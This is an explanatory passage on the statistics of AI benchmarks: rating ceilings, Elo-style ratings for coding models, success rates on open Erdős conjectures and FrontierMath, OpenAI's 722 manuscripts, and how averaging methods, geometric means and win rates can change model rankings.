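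The 30 points were enough for gold, since the cutoff was 29. In 2025 the cutoff was 35, and 30 points would have earned a silver. In 2021, when contestants won only 28% of the available points, 24 was enough for gold. Medals depend on rank among that year's contestants, so "gold-medal level" means a different number of points every year and, quite possibly, a different level of ability.

A perfect score also sets no upper limit on a system's true success rate. Suppose all six problems are equally hard for a system and its results are independent. A system with a 61% chance of solving each problem would solve all six about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, six out of six therefore shows only that the true success rate is at least 61%. It could be 65% or 99.99%, and a harder exam would be needed to narrow the range. For the same reason, the contest can't separate the seven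 students from one another or from the machines.

AI models reached the maximum score in programming a year earlier. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three university students five hours to write programs that pass hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems under contest conditions, while the best human team solved 11. A one-problem lead is weak evidence that the models are better than that team, and because their score was perfect, the contest again can't measure the full gap. Google DeepMind reported that a Gemini model had solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved. At least one human team solved each of the two problems it missed.

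### How ratings place solvers and problems on one scale

Programming contests have a way around the ceiling. They assign a rating to each problem as well as to each contestant, on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. A solver with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

When the solver and the problem have equal ratings, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 1/2. For a solver rated 2700 and a problem rated 3100, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. The same solver's chance falls to 1/(1 + 100), or 1%, on a problem rated 3500 and rises to 91% on one rated 2300.

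The pattern is simpler in odds:

odds = 10^((r − d)/400)

Each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. That means roughly ten times as many successes on problems that a solver almost always fails, and about a tenth as many failures on problems that it almost always solves. This is the same S-shaped logistic curve of θ and b, measured in points, with about 174 points to one unit of log-odds.

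A problem gets its rating from the people who attempted it. If 24 out of 100 contestants with a rating of 2000 solve it, the odds are 24 to 76, or about 10^−0.5. The problem therefore sits half of 400 points above them, at 2200. With contestants of many different ratings, one looks for the value of d that fits all their results best. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates both sides together.)

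The same logic can be used to estimate an AI system's rating from the problems it solves. Suppose a system attempts problems rated 1800, 2200 and 2600 and solves two of them. At a rating of about 2410, its expected chances of solving them are 97%, 77% and 25%, which add up to about two, so 2410 is a reasonable estimate. If it solves all three, no finite rating fits, because the three chances add up to less than three however high the rating is. A contest with rated problems can therefore still be too easy to measure a system, but the rating of its hardest problem shows where its range ends.

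### How LiveCodeBench Pro rates models

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to AI models. It used 584 problems from Codeforces (a website that runs frequent programming contests), ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), each collected before solutions appeared online. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard. Each model got one attempt per problem and no outside tools. The results below are from June 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

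| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Place among human contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 | Top 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 | Top 2.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 | Top 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 12.7% | 0% | 1334 | Top 30.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 | Top 64.2% |

Every model scored zero on the hard problems, so those scores can't distinguish the models, and the medium scores can't distinguish the weakest ones. The rating also uses the human results and gives each model a single number. It shows differences more clearly where percentiles compress them. The top two models are 124 rating points apart but less than one percentile apart. Lower down, where more contestants have similar ratings, a similar gap corresponds to eight or nine percentiles.

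The human curve may not fit the models. According to the formula, a solver rated 1334 has at most a 2% chance of solving any problem rated above 2000. Gemini 2.5 Flash had that rating but solved 12.7% of the medium problems, at least six times the expected share. The published percentages are consistent with tiers of 71 problems each, which would mean the model solved nine medium problems when at most one or two were expected. Luck could hardly explain the difference, although the way Zheng and colleagues estimated the ratings might explain part of it. The model seems to have failed many problems that people find easy and solved some that people find hard, so its success rate fell more slowly than a person's would as problems became harder for humans.

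The results by problem type support the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high performed above the Codeforces grandmaster threshold of 2400 in combinatorics, dynamic programming and a data structure called the segment tree. On interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge, its rating fell to about 1500. A 900-point difference changes the odds by a factor of nearly 180. Human ratings varied less across problem types. A contest with more interactive problems would therefore have given o4-mini-high a rating below 2116.

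Tools also affect a model's rating. Zheng and colleagues cite reports that o4-mini-high scores above 2700 with a terminal and a search engine, nearly 600 points higher than without them. That difference multiplies its odds of solving any given problem by about 29.

### What a rating can and cannot carry

Human contestants are an unusual group to calibrate against. Most students couldn't solve even an easy IMO problem, and many Codeforces users practise for years. A top 1.5% ranking is relative to people who chose to enter. Contestants also work under different conditions from models. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, compared GPT-5.5 with official scores on three IOI tasks. The model averaged 67, 31 and 25 out of 100, beating the average contestant on one task and falling short on the other two. But the contestants could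 submit up to 50 times, with feedback after each attempt, while the model had a single try at medium reasoning effort, so these scores can't show how it would have done under the contestants' rules.

Contest problems also draw repeatedly on the same techniques, and models train on far more past problems than any student could work through. For one version of its model, NVIDIA built training data from almost 16,000 old competition problems. Zheng and colleagues think models did well on segment trees and similar topics because the standard code for them appears word for word in the training data. Testing models on new problems prevents them from recalling answers, but they can still recall methods. Problems also recur outside contests. Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the IMO.

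Rating points are still a meaningful unit because Codeforces contestants enter many contests, and their results tie thousands of problems to one scale. If the rating curve holds, a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a problem, both at 1200 and at 2800. Success rates on separate tests don't share such a scale. *CodeElo* (2025), which also rates models against Codeforces contestants, put OpenAI's o1-mini at 1578. LiveCodeBench Pro put o4-mini-high at 2116 a few months later. The 538-point gap corresponds to about 22 times the odds of solving a typical problem, even though the two models took different tests. This estimate of the improvement is rough because the two projects calculate ratings differently and o4-mini-high's rating depends so much on the type of problem.

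The unit applies only within its own contest system. Codeforces points don't convert into IMO marks, because nothing links the two scales. MOHS ratings don't help, because they are only ordinal. They come from one coach's judgement and aren't fitted to anyone's results.

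## Open research problems, whose difficulty nobody knows

The method that rates Codeforces problems doesn't work for a problem that nobody has solved. If a hundred people rated 2000 all fail to solve a problem, a rating of 3000 fits that result fairly well, 4000 fits it better, 5000 better still, and so on without limit. For most open research problems, nobody even knows how many people have tried, because failed attempts rarely leave a record.

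### Why unsolved doesn't mean hard

How long a problem has been open is a poor substitute for a difficulty rating, because a problem can stay open for decades either because attempts failed or because hardly anyone tried. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues the problems Paul Erdős posed. In their paper on FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved as "obscure, forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them". The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Other problems on the website have occupied whole subfields for decades.

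AI's early successes were mostly on neglected problems. In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. It showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with the successes clustered among the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

Existing methods can also be enough to solve well-known problems. Scientific American describes a result by GPT-6 Astra that looked like a breakthrough until mathematicians traced its key step to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August 2026, people gave one of the problems, a question in group theory, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable. Both proved it in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a post quoted in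 thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This suggests that some problems stay open partly because nobody has given them to a capable system, though it doesn't prove that the older models would have found the result unprompted, since knowing which problem to try helps.

An open problem may also have no solution of the kind the benchmark requires. To solve one of the 50 research problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a system must produce a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. If no such object exists, nobody can solve the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch's estimate that this is true of 10–40% of the problems. A system that solved 30% of all 50 problems would then have solved between 33% and 50% of the solvable ones.

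### Bloom's 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of this trouble by accepting either a proof or a disproof, so a system can still solve an item whose conjecture is false. A few of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms of mathematics. The system must write its argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Bloom picked the conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open. He looked for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom call this choice a "very personal and subjective judgement". The olympiad coach who rates problems on the MOHS scale also relies on judgement, but he can look at a solution before rating a problem.

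The items overlap somewhat. Seven conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea could conceivably settle all seven. Three more are incompatible answers to one question about colouring the plane, so at most one of them can be true.

The five systems tested were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. They had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Astra disproved conjecture 74, about colouring networks, for $218 and proved conjecture 126, about prime factors of sums, for $247. All its other attempts reached the $300 limit, as did every attempt by the other four systems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

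Astra's score of 3% depends on the model's prices. OpenAI had not yet published them, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's actual prices. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because its true cost, $405, was over the limit. Including it would have raised the score to 4%.

The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores too, because a system could find a correct proof of one of Bloom's conjectures and still score nothing if it can't formalize the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in the year, the written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

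Success rates were similar on two lists of Erdős problems that were chosen differently, which suggests that the percentage alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. They used whatever volunteers had already translated into Lean, including variants and parts of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems for difficulty, and Astra's success rate on them was 3%.

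### What happened on repeated attempts

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts at the same conjectures, often with more money and changes to the software. These runs don't count towards the benchmark score, but they are the best evidence of how difficulty varies within the list. The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
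|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solves two of the conjectures almost every time, solves three others some of the time and has never solved the rest. Its 3% score therefore doesn't mean it has a 3% chance on each conjecture. If it did, six successes in six attempts at conjecture 74 would happen less than once in a billion. Because the conjectures clearly aren't equally hard, the log-odds of −3.5 from the first section don't measure how hard each one is for Astra.

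The 172 failures also don't show that all 56 conjectures are far out of reach. Most had only about three attempts each, and a system with a 63% chance of solving a problem would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Astra failed two of its three attempts at each of conjectures 548 and 571. Some of the 56 may well be about as hard as those two, but there is no way to tell which.

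Conjecture 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns how small the largest member of a set of whole numbers can be if all its subsets have different sums. Astra disproved it in two of four attempts. Astra also disproved conjecture 74 with an elementary argument, contrary to what Erdős and his two co-authors suspected when they posed the question. These conjectures had looked hard to Erdős, who was best placed to judge, yet Astra's results on them range from reliable success to repeated failure.

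All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run (about $20,000), and solved two and a half times as many conjectures. Some of the extra money went on solving the same conjectures again, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a larger budget would achieve. It does show that the 3% figure should be reported with its $300 limit.

### What zero or two successes can show

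The four other systems' scores of zero leave a range of possible true rates, just as a perfect olympiad score does. If a system's true success rate on conjectures of this sort is p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of solving none of the 68 is

(1 − p)^68

This falls to 5% when p is 4.3%. A score of zero is therefore compatible with any true rate from 0% to about 4%. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of items, which gives 4.4% here.)

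Astra's two successes give an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 10%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval. The lower part of the exact interval overlaps with the interval for zero successes, so the two scores alone can't show that Astra is better.

All the systems attempted the same conjectures, so they can be compared more precisely, one conjecture at a time. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both failed on 66 conjectures, which give no evidence about which system is better. Astra solved the other two and Sol solved neither. If the systems were equally good, each of these two would be like a coin toss, and both tosses would favour the same system half the time. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided between equally good systems, is therefore 0.5. It would have been below the customary 0.05 only if Astra had solved at least six conjectures that Sol failed, and Sol had solved none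 that Astra failed.

The repeated attempts provide better evidence. After solving conjecture 74 in the benchmark run, Astra solved it again in all five further attempts, while the four other systems had each tried once and failed. If success did not depend on the system, the probability that all five successes among these nine attempts would be Astra's is 1 in 126. The same calculation for conjecture 126 gives 1 in 35. Some of the extra attempts had larger budgets, but every solution of these two conjectures cost less than $300.

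Astra is very probably better at these two conjectures than the other four systems taken together, but the evidence that it is better than any one of them is still weak. For example, Sol made only one attempt at conjecture 74. If success were a matter of luck, there would be a one-in-six chance that the only failure among the six attempts was Sol's.

### What one verified solution can show

A single success shows that an AI's success rate is above zero, but not what the rate is. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI solutions to significant open problems as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. A failure shows much less, because the AI might have succeeded with another attempt or a larger budget, as happened with three of Bloom's conjectures.

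Solving an open problem also gives the first real information about how hard it was, so something like a measure of its difficulty is available only once it is no longer open. Before Astra solved conjecture 74, anyone could have believed that it was far beyond every existing system. Now a system solves it reliably for less than $300.

Announcements often leave out facts needed to judge how impressive a success is. Adamczewski and Bloom report four complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao about this kind of evidence: companies don't announce failures, often don't disclose attempts and costs, and don't make clear how much guidance humans gave or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

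It also helps if somebody judges a problem's importance before an AI solves it. Otherwise, people may conclude that the problem must have been easy because a machine solved it, or profound because it had been open for so long. Will Brian contributed a conjecture to FrontierMath: Open Problems that he and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. He rated it "Moderately Interesting" and predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal. It became the first problem on that benchmark that AI solved, and his view of the result matched his prediction, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

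Verification in Lean also has limits. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

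### Research problems with known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is also a set of research-level mathematics problems, but the people who wrote them know the answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

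Astra therefore scored about 98% on one set of problems labeled "research-level" mathematics and 3% on another in the same month. Both scores belong to versions of one model, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and the conditions rather than from a difference in ability. Somebody has already worked out the answers to Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, or days at the upper end. Bloom's conjectures had remained open for much longer despite specialists' efforts, and they require a complete formal proof.

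First Proof, a project by a team of mathematicians, lies somewhere between the two. The contributors drew its problems from their own research and had short, unpublished proofs for them. The best system got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Expert referees marked the proofs by hand and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof, whereas Lean would reject it.

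Known answers are useful for marking only if they are correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, down from its original 50.

Faulty problems affect high scores much more than low ones. Suppose that a share f of the problems have wrong answers on file and that a system never gets credit for those. If it solves a share s of the sound problems, its published score is

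(1 − f) × s

If f is one third, which is the review's figure for all tiers and may not be right for Tier 4, a system with a published score of 5% solved 7.5% of the sound problems. A system as good as Astra, which solved 97.6% of the sound problems, would have scored only 65%. The faults lower the weak system's score by 2.5 percentage points and the strong system's by over 32, or by 0.4 and 3.1 in log-odds.

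Comparing the original 5% with the corrected 97.6% therefore slightly overstates the improvement. On the assumption above, the like-for-like rise is from 7.5% to 97.6%. Without the correction, Tier 4 would have understated progress by far more, because scores would have stalled at around two thirds and systems might have seemed to have reached the limit of their ability.

Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the order of the systems broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The order probably changed little because every system had lost credit on the same faulty problems. Epoch has tested a selection of older models on the corrected set, and those scores are the ones to use for comparisons over time.

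Epoch AI applied an earlier correction less evenly. In January 2026, it found a mistake in the wording of one Tier 4 problem and gave the corrected version only to models that had scored above 10%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Weaker models kept their old results. Because the set has 48 problems, this could lower a model's score by at most about two percentage points, which is a large share of a score of 5%.

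### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Benchmarks like these report their failures, but companies usually announce only the open problems that their systems have solved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it didn't say how many. Without the number of attempts, the ten results can't be converted into a success rate, and neither can the number of native bugs found in DARPA's final.

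On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and this time said that it had posed about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and a family can include alternative proofs and consequences of one discovery, so dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give the success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, find that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and a solution of special cases for another 27%. They find complete Lean proofs for 42%.

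| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A main result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts only 127 problems with Lean proofs, which would make the last figure 3.2%. The choice of what to count can therefore change the success rate nearly threefold. Leech and colleagues note that an OpenAI announcement the month before had implied a rate of 45%.

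Some of the claimed solutions have already failed. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A few withdrawals would barely change the 9.3%.

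The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the 4,000 problems were. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones its model failed on. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model helped to write its own test, and its success rate depends on which questions it chose as well as its ability to answer them.

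OpenAI also selected which successes to publish, based on whether it considered them significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may therefore have solved other problems that aren't among the 372.

This selection may explain why the success rate is oddly high on important problems. The results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics on a list ranked by AI systems, or 18%, about twice the overall rate. A company that publishes only significant results will publish a larger share of its successes on famous problems than on obscure ones. Alternatively, important problems may be no harder for this model than obscure ones.

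The conditions under which the results were produced are also uncertain. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, with about three hours of computing per solution found. That average excludes the thousands of failures. Sutherland advises treating claims about single prompts as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

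Bloom's list offers a partial check, because he fixed it before the release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. The release therefore settled at most 25% of the list. OpenAI may not have posed all 68 conjectures to its model, so even this figure isn't a success rate. The change is still striking, because four of five leading systems had scored zero on the list two months earlier.

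The new solutions will make later scores harder to compare with the first ones. Future models may train on the published proofs, so Epoch can drop the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest. But the conjectures solved first tend to be the easier ones. Astra solved none of the 51 that remained at the end of October in its benchmark run. A later model that solves 3% of those 51 will have done something harder than Astra did when it solved 3% of the original 68.

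## Averaging scores and ranking systems

The simplest way to turn several success rates into one number is to average them. In an invented example, system A solves 40% of an easier set of problems and 20% of a harder one, while system B solves 60% and 5%. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 32.5% to 30%. If the harder set counts double, A leads, 26.7% to 23.3%.

The order changes with the mix of easier and harder work, as it did for the crossing success curves in the first section.

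### What the weights mean

A weighted average of success rates is

average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is the system's success rate on benchmark i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the expected success rate on the pooled test described in the first section. With other weights, the pooled test draws a share wᵢ of its tasks from benchmark i.

The average is therefore meaningful when the weights describe work that somebody has to do. If four in five of a firm's tasks resemble the easier set, the right weights are 80% and 20%, and B is better, with an expected success rate of 49% to A's 36%. The firm can also weight tasks by their value. If each easier task earns $10 and each harder one $100, ten tasks bring in an average of $72 with A and $58 with B, assuming that failures cost nothing.

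Most published averages aren't based on such a workload. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on how benchmark makers happen to divide up the questions. If someone splits the easier set into two benchmarks with the same scores, those questions get two thirds of the total weight, and B's lead grows from 2.5 to 8.3 percentage points. Pooling the questions isn't neutral either, because each set's weight then depends on how many questions it has. With 300 easier problems and 50 harder ones, B leads 52% to 37%.

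A benchmark's influence on the average can also differ from its official weight. In the first section's invented example, one extra unit of ability raises the plain average of the three tests by 11 points, and about 70% of that rise comes from the middle test, which has only a third of the weight. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out that averages in general give developers more credit for progress on tasks where points are easier to gain. If every system scores between 95% and 97% on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks, that benchmark can change the gap between two systems' averages by at most 0.2 points, however important its subject is.

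### When weights can change the order

With two systems and two benchmarks, the weight at which the ranking changes is easy to calculate. B leads by 20 points on the easier set and A leads by 15 on the harder one, so they tie when the harder set has a weight of 20 / (20 + 15), or about 57%. A ranks first above that weight and B below it. This threshold is more useful than either average because readers only have to decide whether harder problems make up more or less than 57% of what matters to them.

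*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) reports roughly these scores for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, with Tiers 1–3 as the easier set and Tier 4 as the harder one. The post doesn't make clear which model got which pair of scores, and the 60% looks too high. About a third of FrontierMath's problems have fatal errors, so a score of 60% would mean solving about 90% of the sound ones, which would be surprising for a model that scored only 5% on Tier 4. Lizka warns that the post wasn't carefully vetted, so the example is best treated as hypothetical.

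In one case nobody needs to argue about weights. Suppose system X scores at least as high as system Y on every benchmark and higher on at least one. X is then said to dominate Y. The difference between their averages is

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

If X scores at least as high as Y on every benchmark and higher on at least one, X has the higher weighted average for any positive weights, because each weighted difference adds to X's lead or leaves it unchanged. If X leads on one benchmark and Y on another, either can have the higher average, because nearly all the weight can go to a benchmark where that system leads.

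Dominance also holds under any rescaling that keeps the order of scores on each benchmark, such as a switch from percentages to log-odds. It can be used without knowing how hard the benchmarks are. However, it gives only the order of the two systems, not the size of the gap between them.

Dominance is common when the tests are similar and the systems are far apart. The five models in the LiveCodeBench Pro results from June 2025 make ten pairs, and in nine of them one model dominates the other, scoring at least as high at every difficulty level. In the tenth pair, DeepSeek R1 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on easy problems but lost on medium ones. The gap on medium ones is probably two problems, so it could easily be luck.

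Dominance is harder to find among the leading models of autumn 2026, which are closer together and are given more varied tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both beat GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase, a test built on long office projects. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents. Artificial Analysis also reported that Astra beat Opus 5 by 59.1% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. There is therefore no dominance in either direction between Astra and either Claude model.

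A model that leads the index by six points can still score lower on an individual test. Fable 5.1 scored 53 that month and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, but Sol did slightly better on GDP.pdf, with 28.2%. Astra leads Sol, its predecessor, on AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, but these are only three of the index's ten tests.

Perfect dominance is a demanding standard when scores contain noise. If one system is truly better on all ten benchmarks and has a 90% chance of scoring higher on each in a single run, it will lead on all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Small exceptions to dominance also may not matter much. Sol would overtake Fable 5.1 only if the weight of GDP.pdf rose from 10% to about three quarters of the index, with the other tests keeping their relative weights. Few users would want that, so ranking Fable 5.1 above Sol is reasonable for most kinds of work that the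 index covers. But Fable 5.1 and Astra both scored 53, so a small change in the weights could put either one first.

### Subtracting the guessing rate

A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% on a test with four answer choices. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its score is then

s = k + (1 − k)g

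and solving for k gives

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, used this formula on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Its *Scores Normalization* gives the example of a 60% score on GPQA, a four-choice test, which becomes 46.67%. A score of 70% on a two-choice test and one of 60% on a three-choice test both become 40%. The leaderboard counted any score below the guessing rate as zero.

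This correction makes random guessing score zero on every test. The formula depends only on the number of answer choices, so an easy four-choice test and a hard one get the same adjustment, although Hugging Face says the correction also accounts for varying difficulty. On tests where guessing doesn't help, such as FrontierMath, g is close to zero and scores barely change, so the correction would not remove the reversal between A and B.

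Correcting scores for guessing changes how much each benchmark affects the average. The correction divides by 1 − g, where g is the score expected from guessing, so it doubles every gap between systems on a two-choice test and leaves the gaps on an open-answer test unchanged. Suppose system A scores 80% on a two-choice test and 30% on an open-answer test, while system B scores 70% and 42%. B leads in the raw average by 56% to 55%, but after the correction A leads by 45% to 41%. The correction is still worth making if the average is meant to show what the systems know, but whoever computes the average has to choose the weights with the corrected scores in mind.

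### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended it for summarising tests of computers, where people often report each running time as a multiple of the time on a reference machine. Suppose one program takes 1 second on machine P and 4 seconds on machine Q, while another takes 4 seconds on P and 1 second on Q. With P as the reference, Q's ratios are 4 and 0.25, and their ordinary average is about 2.1, so Q looks more than twice as slow as P. Using Q as the reference reverses the result.

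The geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1, so the machines tie whichever one is the reference. The textbook extract *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that this holds because the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios. For the same reason, multiplying every system's score on one benchmark by a constant never changes how the systems rank.

The geometric mean of the success rates puts A well ahead of B, because A's 20% on the harder set is four times B's 5%, while B's 60% on the easier set is only 1.5 times A's 40%. But B ranks first if we use failure rates, because its geometric mean is lower.

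| Way of combining the two sets | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 30% | 32.5% | B |
| Average, harder set counted twice | 26.7% | 23.3% | A |
| Geometric mean of success rates | 28.3% | 17.3% | A |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 69.3% | 61.6% | B |
| Average of log-odds | −0.90 | −1.27 | A |
| Number of sets won | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The geometric mean of success rates suits a job in which a system must solve one task from each set and a single failure ruins the job. If the results are independent, A completes such a job 8% of the time (40% of 20%) and B 3%. For separate tasks, the ordinary average gives the expected success rate.

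Zeros also distort geometric means. Any geometric mean that included FrontierMath Erdős would be zero for the four systems that scored zero there, however well they did elsewhere, and Astra would rank first because of its results on two conjectures.

Averaging log-odds avoids the conflict between ranking by successes and ranking by failures, because swapping the two only changes the sign. If the simple logistic model from the first section held, the difficulties would cancel, and the difference between two systems' average log-odds would equal their difference in ability. But under that model, either A or B would be better on both sets. The model doesn't fit them because they have different strengths, and no choice of mean can turn those into a single ability.

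### Ranks and win rates

Another approach uses only the order of the systems on each benchmark, not the size of their scores. HELM, a suite of language model benchmarks from Stanford, popularized the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins across all tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that, if there are no ties, this gives the same ranking as the average rank and the Borda count, an old voting method that awards points for each place.

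Win rates avoid the need to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another, but the order of two systems can depend on which other systems are included. When only A and B are compared, each wins one set, so both have a win rate of 50%. Suppose system C is added, scoring 50% on the easier set and 3% on the harder one. B then leads because it beats C on both sets and wins three of its four comparisons, while A wins two of four. If system D is added instead, scoring 30% and 10%, A leads with three wins out of four to B's two.

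A and B themselves have not changed. C helps B because C is a weaker version of B, and D helps A for the same reason. A company could therefore improve its best model's rank by also entering a slightly worse model with the same strengths.

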